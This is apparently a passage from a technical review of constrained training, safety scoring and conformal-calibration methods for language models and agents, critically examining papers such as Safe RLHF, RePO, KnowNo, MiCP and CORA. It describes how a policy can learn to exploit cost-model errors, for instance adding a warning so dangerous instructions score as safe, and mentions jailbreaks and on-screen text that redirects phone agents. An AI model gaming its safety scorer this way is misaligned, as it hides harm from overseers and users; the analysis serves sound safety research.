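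With Safe RLHF, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. These gains can't be attributed to the cost limit alone, because each round of training also added new prompts and labels. A narrower test compared Safe RLHF's Lagrangian method with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and moderate weights still did worse than Safe RLHF.

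### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

Safe RLHF gives a safe response a negative cost, whereas a safe step in Safety Gym has a cost of 0. When costs are averaged, the negative cost can offset the positive cost of a harmful response, which Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". In their example, two responses with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

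If every safe response had a cost of −10 and every harmful one a cost of 5, the average cost would meet the limit as long as no more than two thirds of responses were harmful. Training could also lower the average by making refusals safer, without changing any harmful answers.

Scoring each response as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not removes the extra credit for very safe answers. The average is then the share of harmful responses, and a limit of 0.02 caps it at 2%. But those harmful responses may all concern the same subject. If one prompt in fifty asks about a certain poison, a model that always answers those prompts with dangerous instructions still meets the limit, provided its other responses are harmless.

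Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only costs above zero. Apart from the KL penalty, it maximises

E[R(x, y)] − λ · E[max(0, C(x, y))],

where x is the prompt and y the response. As with the expected excess over a budget, safe responses cannot offset harmful ones. The algorithm trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and on unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The weight λ never falls during training. Peng and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to requiring C ≤ 0 for every response if λ may grow without bound. Their program caps λ, however, so some violations may remain worthwhile for the policy.

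The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) introduces SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
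| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was almost 7 units below the limit, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO reduced the unsafe share to 8.5% and slightly raised the average helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF lowered. RePO did not achieve its stated aim of making every response safe.

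The last two columns are not directly comparable because the GPT-4 evaluation used a largely different set of prompts. That evaluation is more independent, since the cost model in the third column also supplied the training signal. RePO ranked first in the GPT-4 evaluation too, but about 30% of its responses were rated unsafe.

Later methods replace the average in other ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires high confidence in safety and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation.

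### Errors in the cost model

All these limits apply to the score, so their reliability depends on the model that produces it. The cost model in the first round of Safe RLHF correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful. In the next two rounds, accuracy was about 85%. When the models compared two responses to identify the more harmful one, they were wrong about a quarter of the time.

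Such errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a cost model misclassifies 14% of safe responses and 14% of harmful ones. If 2.45% of responses are harmful, it flags about 16% of all responses. If the harmful share doubles to 4.9%, it flags about 17.5%, so a limit on flagged responses would be largely insensitive to the doubling. Researchers also reuse these cost models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm signal from one that the Safe RLHF group released.

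Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, measured what a biased scorer does to a limit. The experiments trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads text and images, with a 10% limit on harmful assistance and another 10% limit on refusals of legitimate requests. A Lagrange multiplier between zero and its cap stops changing only when the scorer's average equals the limit. If that average is higher than the true rate by b, the true rate settles at

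limit − b.

A scorer that underestimates harm by 5 percentage points therefore turns a 10% limit into a 15% limit.

One scorer overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so meeting the limit would have required an impossible true rate of −6%. The multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, although it was refusing only about 2% of legitimate requests. This pressure weakened the harm limit. On 1,037 adversarial test prompts, 7.6% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% after training without limits. When Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled responses, the share of harmful responses fell to 4.8%.

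In another test, Han cubed the probabilities from a different scorer. Cubing lowers every probability between 0 and 1 but preserves their order, so a test of how well the scorer ranks responses would not detect the change. With the cubed scores, the limit appeared to be met almost from the start, and the harm multiplier returned to zero in all three training runs, so the limit stopped constraining training. Of the responses to test prompts, 12.2% were harmful, compared with 7.5% with the unaltered scorer.

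The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a limit. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. If p is a response's harm score and λ is the penalty multiplier, the penalised reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − (1 + λ)p. Standard GRPO divides the differences between rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. Both contain the factor 1 + λ, so it cancels. In Han's runs, λ rose above 3 without reducing harm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by standardising reward and cost separately before weighting them, and Han's 4.8% result used this method.

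Han imposed the cubed scores from outside. A policy can also learn to exploit the cost model's mistakes, because training favours responses with high rewards and low cost scores, and a harmful response that the cost model misjudges may have both. If a warning at the top makes dangerous instructions score as safe, the policy may learn to add one every time. The average cost then meets the limit, so a guarantee about cost holds, but the responses are as harmful as before. The cost model's earlier test accuracy would be weak evidence that its scores are still correct, because researchers measured it on responses from a policy that had not yet learned the trick.

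The evidence for this kind of gaming is less direct than the evidence for bias. Peng and colleagues scaled their reward and cost terms partly to stop models from producing meaningless text that scores well, but they do not report how much harm such exploits could hide. Han found that the scorer's error on harmful requests changed as the policy changed, so he collected labels from throughout a training run. A correction based only on the original model's responses could have become outdated during training.

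Even the final measurements rely on an imperfect judge. Han's main judge is a language model. In a check of 200 responses, weighted to represent the full set, it flagged as harmful 72% of those that a human annotator considered harmful.

### Constraints that are not cost limits

Chen and colleagues start from a CMDP but don't solve one, because their method, SaP, has no expected total cost and no reward to maximise. SaP leaves the language model's weights unchanged and uses texts labelled safe or unsafe to learn a safe region for the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each side is one learned constraint. Before each token, the program checks whether the activations lie inside the region. If they don't, it looks for the smallest change that would bring them back.

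The researchers tested SaP against nine ways of tricking a model into giving harmful answers. For each model, SaP's training data included examples of the three most effective ones.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, original | Attacks that succeed, with SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed. But under many attacks the steered Ministral model produced incoherent text, which lowers the attack success rate without giving users a sensible refusal. Chen and colleagues also tried steering with an ordinary neural classifier. On Llama2, the classifier was better than SaP at telling safe text from unsafe (97% accuracy against 91%) but worse at preventing attacks, so accuracy on labelled text was a poor predictor of how well a constraint would work.

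Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, constrain the training updates. Their method, NSPO, rewards the policy for responses that a safety classifier accepts, and tries to keep this training from damaging other abilities. Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, and the columns of K are the inputs produced by ordinary prompts about mathematics, code and common sense. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

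(W + Δ)K = WK,

and the layer's output for those inputs stays the same. NSPO removes the part of each update that would change it. The method sets no limit on expected harm, so this is not the usual CMDP either. Preservation is approximate, because the program ignores directions that the ordinary prompts use only slightly.

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with Safe RLHF on two models that had already received safety training. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

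| Model and training | Harmful on HarmBench | Harmful on SORRY-Bench | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, before | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 44.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 38.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% |

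Safe RLHF left both models worse on HarmBench than before training. The developers of a competing method did these training runs, so the settings may not have suited Safe RLHF. But a Lagrangian method can produce this outcome by design. If a model starts well below the limit on harm, the multiplier falls to zero and training optimises only helpfulness until harm rises to the limit. Niu and colleagues did not test whether this happened. A company with an already cautious model would need to set the limit below the model's current level of harm, or training could make the model less safe.

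### A customer-service agent with a voucher limit

Software can record some agent costs exactly, so they need no learned model. Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained an agent to settle complaints about late, damaged or missing food deliveries and similar problems (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026). The agent talks with a customer for up to 15 turns and may offer a voucher as compensation. Each voucher counts as a cost, and the limit on the voucher rate is 30%. The reward combines the customer's satisfaction with a language model's rating of the agent's conduct at each turn.

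The training problem is a CMDP over whole conversations, solved with a Lagrangian method. To reduce oscillation, the multiplier responds to the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the latest change. Another language model plays the customers, using profiles drawn from real service logs. The easy and hard settings differ in their mix of cooperative and uncooperative customers.

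| Agent | Satisfaction (1–5), hard | Voucher rate, hard | Satisfaction (1–5), easy | Voucher rate, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 1.88 | 37.9% | 2.09 | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, imitation of good dialogues | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, constrained training | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, constrained training | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |

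The larger model met the limit in both settings, but the smaller one exceeded it in both. In the easy setting, the larger model was under the limit by only 1.3 points, and the standard deviation over three tests was 3.8 points. It had already met the limit in that setting before training, so training mainly improved satisfaction.

Tests on the smaller model isolate the effect of the multiplier. Without any penalty, the voucher rate was 38.8%. A simpler multiplier update lowered it to 34.5%, and the full method to 30.8%. A fixed penalty met the limit easily, at 24.6%, but satisfaction fell from 2.74 to 2.52.

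Counting vouchers exactly avoids the cost model's errors, but the reward still comes from other models. The agent may have learned to score well with the simulated customer that grades it, and real customers may react differently. The 30% limit is also an average over customers, so an agent could stay under it while giving vouchers to everyone who argues and none to polite people with equally good claims.

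Other recent studies also use costs that software can count. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) covers requests to websites, waiting time and failures. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets a hard budget for tool calls in every run.

Harm from tool use is harder to count, and some researchers include it in the reward instead of setting a limit on it. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, had a language model compare pairs of complete runs and based the agent's reward on those comparisons. This halved one 7-billion-parameter model's score on harmful tasks. *RUBAS* (2026) combines safe tool use and task completion in a single reward. Such training can make an agent safer, but it gives the operator no limit to check the result against.

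The largest model trained under a cost limit in these experiments has 14 billion parameters and dealt with simulated customers. None of the experiments documents a laboratory using constrained training in a product.

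## Experiments on coverage in robot planners and question-answering pipelines

When researchers already know the right answers, they can test coverage by counting how often the prediction sets contain them and comparing the result with the target. This doesn't require a learned judge of harm. But a system can reach any target by returning huge sets or asking for help every time, so coverage means little without a measure of how useful the sets were.

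### KnowNo's trials in 2023

Ren and colleagues tested their robot planner, KnowNo, in simulation and on real robots, mostly with Google's PaLM-2L language model. At each step the robot has five lettered options, and it asks a person for help unless exactly one option passes the calibrated threshold. Each set of tasks had its own 400 calibration scenarios.

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following ambiguous instructions. Some instructions used an unusual word for an object, some a vague number such as "a few blocks", and some a vague position such as "next to the green bowl". Each method had a target success rate of 85% and was tested in 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. The main alternative, Simple Set, adds options, most probable first, until their probabilities sum to the desired level, which works only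 if the model's probabilities are accurate. At some success rates, the robot needed up to 24% less help with KnowNo than with Simple Set.

One of the real robots sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. This took several steps, so Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole runs, with a target success rate of 75%. Another robot carried out single instructions in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. For example, it might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there were two bowls, one of them metal. The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so that the two would differ mainly in how much help they needed.

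| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Average options in set | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of runs |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | – | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of runs |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of runs |
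| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – | Never |

The sorting result is just above its target, but each method had only 50 trials. At that sample size, a result of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 87%, so the test is a weak check on the guarantee. In the kitchen, the robot completed the task in only 76% of runs. KnowNo's theorem does not cover failures to carry out a correct plan.

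KnowNo's benefit over a robot that asks about every step is that it asks fewer questions. In the sorting test it acted without help in 42% of steps, but it still asked a person for help at least once in 46 of 50 runs.

Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen planning test with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E. The plan was still right 87% of the time, but the prediction sets grew, as expected with a poorer model, and requests for help rose from 67% to 86%.

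Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, fine-tuned the model for use with conformal prediction, aiming to reduce its requests for help. When the prediction set contains the right action and at least one alternative, they add a penalty that grows with the gap between the model's confidence in the strongest alternative and the threshold. If the set omits the right action, the penalty is zero and ordinary training on right answers continues. The method recalculates the threshold at intervals as the model changes. Wang and colleagues report smaller sets and fewer requests for help than with other kinds of fine-tuning, though the finished model still needs a new calibration.

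### What PASC's 96.4% measures

PASC calibrates on the largest score in each run. Kotte tested it on a pipeline that extracts information from news sentences. The first stage finds names, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns it one of 18 types, such as person or organisation. Kotte calibrated on 1,000 sentences and tested on 500, using five different splits. The table gives the reported joint coverage.

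| Target | Separate calibration | Union bound | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

At the 90% target, PASC has the highest coverage of the three methods, and all three have an average set size of 1.083. Kotte concludes that PASC increases coverage without enlarging the sets.

The scores in this test come from the label, entry and type that the models ranked highest, not from the true answers. If the model labels "Washington" as a place with 99% confidence when the sentence is about the president, the score is 0.01 and the stage counts as covered. The 96.4% can therefore be calculated without any labelled sentences. Kotte checked 200 predictions by hand and found that the largest score was below the threshold exactly when all three scores were, but this holds for any three numbers.

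The result also conflicts with the paper's theorem, which caps coverage at 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 90.1% here. Chance variation between samples of this size is about 1.6 percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain an excess of 6.3 points. Tied scores might explain it, although the theorem includes no condition about ties. Coverage was 96.4% at both the 90% and 95% targets and did not vary between splits, as would happen if many sentences shared the threshold score.

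Ties can only raise coverage, so they cannot explain why it was 76.6% at the 80% target. A likely cause is that the test sentences differed from the calibration sentences. In a separate check at a 90% target, the name-finding stage had 86.0% coverage on the actual test set. When Kotte pooled the calibration and test sets and split them at random 200 times, average coverage was 90.2%. This confirms that the program works, as Kotte says, but the gap also suggests that the original sets were not exchangeable. A version of the union bound with tuned failure rates also fell short, with 83.4% coverage at a 90% target.

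The set sizes are puzzling too. On the same calibration sentences, PASC's shared threshold is at least as high as each threshold from separate calibration, so PASC's sets can gain answers but not lose them. If a sentence counted as covered only when its sets contained the true answers, each of the additional 9.9% of sentences that PASC covers would have at least one more answer in its sets. The average set size over the three stages would then rise from 1.083 to at least 1.116. The reported average stayed at 1.083, but it may describe only the last stage, because it matches that stage's set size in every row of the full results.

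Kotte also applied the thresholds to Twitter messages and Wikipedia text. PASC and the union bound had 100% coverage on both, while separate calibration fell to 64.8% on Twitter and 59.0% on Wikipedia. Kotte gives no set sizes for these tests, and the scores don't depend on the true answers, so 100% coverage could mean that the thresholds accepted everything.

The maximum-score proof is still correct for scores of the true answers, but this experiment did not test it. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* does define coverage by the true labels. Its pipeline classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. With the union bound and a 90% target, joint coverage averaged 92.7% over 12 combinations of model and data. This is between the 90.25% expected if the two stages missed independently and the 95% expected if they missed on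 the same cases. The paper does not measure how often the prediction sets would have forced the system to call an analyst.

### Deciding when to stop searching

KnowNo and PASC work through a given series of steps, but an agent that answers questions often has to decide how many steps to take. One search may be enough for an easy question, while a harder one needs several. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, calibrate this decision together with the final prediction set. Their method, MiCP, allows up to three turns of searching and answering. Each turn works as follows:

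1. The agent retrieves ten passages from Wikipedia and drops those below a relevance threshold. Calibration sets this threshold to keep about 90% of the useful passages that the searches find.
2. The language model answers the question 15 times, and the program groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. The program measures disagreement by the normalised entropy, −Σ f ln f / ln 15, where f is each group's share of the samples. The entropy is 0 if all 15 answers agree and 1 if all differ.
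4. If the answers agree closely enough, the agent stops. Otherwise it begins another turn.

The final set contains every group from any turn so far whose share of the samples passes a further threshold. If the agent has used all its turns, the program adds the option "Can't Answer".

Stopping is a mistake if no sample so far contains the right answer. To set the limit for turn t, Zhou and colleagues therefore take the calibration questions that are still running and have no right answer among their samples. They choose an entropy threshold that would wrongly stop only a share αₜ of them. These shares are the error budgets for the turns, and they must satisfy

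Σ (1 − cₜ) αₜ ≤ (1 − c) α.

Here cₜ is the share of questions still running whose samples include a right answer by turn t, and c is the share of all questions whose samples include one after the last turn. Suppose α is 10%, few questions stop early, and a right answer has appeared for 50%, 65% and 75% of questions after turns one, two and three. The right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. Budgets of 2%, 2% and 3.2% use it up, because 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.025. A larger budget for the first turn lets more questions stop there but leaves less for later turns. A search on 300 separate questions sets the split.

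Zhou and colleagues' stated guarantee is that, for at least 1 − α of questions, the set contains the right answer if any turn's samples include it, and "Can't Answer" if none do.

### Whether MiCP's budgets add up

The set can miss the right answer because the agent stopped before it appeared, or because it appeared too rarely to pass the final threshold. The budgets limit premature stops to (1 − c)α of all questions. The final threshold should exclude the right answer for at most a share α of the questions where it appeared, which is at most cα of all questions. The two limits add up to α. In the example, they are 2.5% of questions for premature stops and 7.5% for rare answers.

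The published proof takes a different approach and omits a case. Suppose the agent stops after one turn, but the right answer would first have appeared in the third turn's samples. The guarantee counts this as a failure, but the proof considers only the final threshold here, which cannot restore an answer that the agent never sampled. The budgets can cover the case, because the thresholds also limit premature stops on questions that would have become answerable later. The main text also sets the final threshold using questions whose answer appeared before stopping, whereas the appendix uses questions whose answer appeared at any turn.

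A more serious problem is that the stopping rule, as written, compares the threshold with the wrong quantity. Zhou and colleagues calibrate the threshold on entropy, which is low when answers agree, but the written rule stops the agent when the largest group's share of the samples exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and 6 of 15 answers agree while the other nine all differ. The entropy is 0.74, so the agent should continue. But the largest group's share is 0.40, or 0.33 after the method's small correction, so the written rule stops the agent. The program may compare entropies correctly, in which case only the description is wrong.

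Even with the right rule, the calibration is not quite split conformal prediction, because the same 300 questions set the stopping thresholds and then the final one. Each calibration question therefore influences the turn at which it stops, while a new question does not, so their scores are not strictly exchangeable. Separate calibration sets would fix this. The proof also treats the shares cₜ and c as exact, although they are estimates. If 100 calibration questions still lack an answer and the budget is 2%, the threshold depends on about two of them.

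The relevance filter adds another dependence between turns, because it changes what the model reads and therefore what it searches for next. Lin and colleagues warn that standard conformal methods do not directly apply to trajectories in which each step depends on the full history. MiCP's experimental results are therefore better evidence of how it performs than its theorem.

### MiCP's results

Zhou and colleagues tested three language models on five sets of questions, with 300 test questions in each of three random splits. Most tests used adaptive retrieval, in which the model keeps searching until it has enough evidence. One used ReAct, in which an agent alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searches. Coverage met or exceeded the target in nearly every case, for targets from 75% to 95%.

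The table shows how many turns the agents used and how many answers were in the final set, averaged over all five targets. Without early stopping, every question takes three turns.

| Questions | Qwen3.5-9B: turns | Qwen3.5-9B: set size with / without early stopping | GPT-4o-mini: turns | GPT-4o-mini: set size with / without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.56 | 10.8 / 11.5 | 2.50 | 3.5 / 2.7 |
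| HotpotQA, ReAct | 2.52 | 11.9 / 12.9 | 2.59 | 4.4 / 3.8 |
| Natural Questions | 2.62 | 19.6 / 21.2 | 3.00 | 5.8 / 5.8 |
| TriviaQA | 2.53 | 5.6 / 5.8 | 2.49 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| MuSiQue | 2.71 | 43.3 / 42.0 | 2.87 | 19.6 / 25.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.78 | 7.3 / 8.6 | 2.29 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

Early stopping saved about 18% of turns with Qwen, 13% with GPT-4o-mini and 8% with the third model, Gemma-2-9B. The sets were larger with early stopping in five of the 18 combinations of model and test, although Zhou and colleagues write that it consistently reduces set size.

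On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, Qwen's sets contained 43 answers on average. Fifteen samples in each of three turns make 45 answers, so the sets ruled out almost none of them, although the notation may allow a fourth turn, which would make 60. A user learns little from 43 candidate answers, even if one of them is right.

Coverage also does not show how many questions the system could answer. The program always adds "Can't Answer" after the last turn, so a question that reaches that point without a right answer among its samples automatically counts as covered. The paper does not report how many questions had a right answer among the samples, so its coverage results could come from a system that answers most questions or one that mostly declines.

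### Reasoning steps that depend on one another

A worked solution to a mathematics problem can contain correct and incorrect steps. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto splits a model's answer into separate claims and removes the doubtful ones until everything left is true with a chosen probability. It judges each claim on its own, so it may delete step 2 but keep step 3, which relies on it.

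In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) count a claim as correct only if it follows from the problem, accepted facts and the earlier claims that were kept. They had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. Each claim has a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five alternative answers. At any threshold, the program keeps the claims with lower risk, then removes any that depend on a removed claim. Calibration finds how high the threshold can go before the kept claims include an error.

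On problems from the MATH dataset, the method kept close to 80% of claims at 90% coverage and nearly 90% of claims at 85% coverage. The older method fell short of its coverage targets under this stricter definition. Retention matters because an empty answer contains no errors and so counts as a success. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, so roughly 58% of all outputs were both error-free and complete enough to be useful.

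The filtered answers also helped when Rubin-Toles and colleagues returned them to the model and asked it to fill the gaps. With a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% after the new filtering but only to 26% after the older method, which suggests that isolated true claims are a poor basis for completing an argument.

The lower bound on coverage holds even when GPT-4o's graphs contain errors, provided that people check the retained steps as a whole, because calibration then counts any bad output as a failure. Poor graphs make the method remove more steps than necessary. The researchers also used a less laborious labelling method that assumes the graphs are correct. They found that GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long answers with many claims, which most resemble an agent's run.

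### Finding the decisive error in a failed run

In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) look for the decisive error in a failed run, the earliest one from which the agents could not recover. Their prediction set is a continuous sequence of steps, so that a person can read it in order or a program can restart from its first step.

A language model gives each step a suspicion score. Right filtration starts at the first step and keeps adding steps while their total score, divided by the length of the run, stays within a threshold. This conformal threshold comes from the totals up to and including the known error in each calibration run. Left filtration does the same from the end of the run, and a two-way version keeps the steps that both select. The usual ranking argument guarantees that the selected steps contain the decisive error at the chosen rate.

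The main test on real data used 184 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive error. At 80% coverage, the best version removed about 31% of the steps, leaving an engineer to read the rest. It did better on artificial failures in mathematics problems when the errors fell mostly in one part of the run. Right filtration removed up to 71% of steps when most errors came early.

The position of the errors seems to explain much of this success. One of the scoring models identified the decisive step in 11.0% of the artificial failures, slightly below the 11.8% expected from guessing. Yet right filtration removed as many steps using its scores as it did using those of a specially trained model that was right 73% of the time. Feng and colleagues count this as an advantage, because labelled failures are scarce. But it also means the method may mainly be learning that errors tend to come early,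 which would be little help with an agent whose errors come at other points.

They also restarted failed runs from the beginning of the predicted stretch and told the agents what had gone wrong. Between 68% and 77% of these runs then succeeded, compared with 67% to 76% of runs restarted from the single most suspicious step. The differences were within one standard deviation. The guarantee assumes one decisive error per run, so it does not apply when several small mistakes accumulate.

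### Sets that cannot contain the right answer

For many of these systems, a warning or a refusal counts as coverage when the system has no right answer to offer. The two hypothetical question-answering systems below both have 90% coverage in this sense.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer alone | 70% | 15% |
| The right answer among several | 15% | 35% |
| A justified "Can't Answer" | 5% | 40% |
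| A miss | 10% | 10% |

System A gives a usable answer in most cases, while System B leaves most of the work to somebody else. To tell them apart, a reader needs the set sizes, the abstention rate and the share of questions for which no sampled answer was correct.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) reports these quantities more fully than most papers. The method asks each question several times, ranks the distinct answers by frequency and calibrates how many of the top answers to include in a set. It guarantees, at a chosen rate, that the set either contains an acceptable answer or carries a flag that the answer may lie outside the samples. With a 90% target, the set itself contained an acceptable answer for at least 94.9% of the questions with an acceptable sample in each of the 15 main tests.

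The flag can also appear too often to be useful. Suppose calibration requires the top two answers, and all ten samples for a new question agree. The program raises the flag because there is no second answer, even though the model was fully consistent. Mouzouni therefore also reports how often the most frequent answer alone is acceptable. This ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All of these tests used single questions rather than multi-step runs.

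*From Debate to Decision*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, calibrates the pooled opinion of three language models that debate multiple-choice questions, producing a set of possible answers. The system acts if the set contains one answer, refers the question to a person if it contains several, and sends it for review if the set is empty. At a 95% target, the system stopped 81.9% of the cases in which the models had agreed on a wrong answer. That figure should be judged alongside how many correct answers the system also held back, since referring every question would stop all the wrong ones.

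## Tests of limits on harmful actions, under attack and on unfamiliar data

Referring a doubtful answer to a person takes time, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse. Several systems from 2026 therefore put a calibrated filter between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, a separate program scores its risk, and the action goes ahead only if the score is at or below a threshold set by conformal risk control.

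### CORA on mobile phones

CORA, which Feng and colleagues published in April 2026, filters the actions of agents that operate phones by tapping, typing and swiping. Its risk model scores the specific action the agent proposes on the current screen, so it can distinguish a tap on "Cancel" from a tap on "Confirm Transfer". A second model examines rejected actions and either stops the task, asks the user to confirm or sends the agent back to reconsider. Both models receive the user's original goal separately from the text on the screen, so a malicious pop-up cannot easily pass for a request from the user.

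In a test on 1,075 proposed actions with a 5% limit on harm, CORA executed 89.95% of the actions and sent the other 10.05% to the second model. Harmful executed actions made up 2.42% of all proposals, which was within the limit. Five fixed thresholds also met the limit, with harm rates from 0.56% to 1.86%. Calibration chose a higher threshold than these five, so the agent executed slightly more actions on its own and did slightly more harm. Feng and colleagues describe the 1,075 actions both as a calibration pool and as holdout data, so the threshold may have been chosen using the same data that tested it. In another comparison at the same threshold, the harm rate was 5.67%, above the limit.

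The main benchmark, Phone-Harm, has 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps. In a third of these tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest, the agent is prone to a damaging mistake. Another 150 tasks are harmless. People wrote all the tasks independently of the calibration data, so the guarantee does not apply to these tasks.

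On the harmful tasks, CORA executed 79.8% of steps, and harmful executed steps made up 4.37% of the total. AutoGLM, a phone agent without the filter, had a lower harm rate of 3.58% but executed only 44% of steps. Feng and colleagues call the share of steps executed "goal achievement", although it doesn't measure whether the agent finished the task. CORA interrupted 19.23% of steps in the harmful tasks and only 0.42% in the harmless ones. On MobileRisk, another benchmark, CORA distinguished less well between safe and unsafe cases, flagging 76% of the unsafe ones but also 54% of the safe ones.

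A language model judged whether each step in Phone-Harm was harmful. For two of the three kinds of task, it was instructed to answer "no" when the evidence was insufficient, which tends to lower the measured harm rate.

Feng and colleagues promise a limit on harm per executed action, but CORA's formula limits harm per proposed action. In the first test, a harm rate of 2.42% of proposed actions is equivalent to 2.69% of executed ones. On Phone-Harm's harmful tasks, the reported harm rate was 4.37% of all steps, or 5.34% of executed steps. A 5% limit on those tasks would therefore have been met for proposed actions but exceeded for executed ones.

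### From single actions to whole runs

Even a limit that holds for every kind of action allows a lot of harm over a long run. With a 1% limit per action and 50 proposed actions, the expected number of harmful actions can reach 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 per run. At that rate, about 40% of runs contain at least one harmful action if harmful actions occur independently, and half do if no run contains more than one. A company could divide a 1% limit for the whole run equally among the 50 actions, but the limit for each action would then be 0.02%, which requires at least 4,999 calibration actions.

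Some harm also comes from a combination of steps. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. Each step may look harmless on its own. CORA's harm labels could miss such a leak because they depend only on the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action.

Yu and colleagues instead calibrate a rule for stopping the whole run. For each possible threshold, their program replays recorded runs up to the first action that scores above it, then checks whether anything harmful has already happened. The loss is 1 if it has and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold lets a run continue longer and cannot undo earlier harm, so the loss is monotone, as conformal risk control requires. The limit then applies to the expected share of runs with harm, if whole runs are exchangeable.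 *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a similar guarantee under the same assumption.

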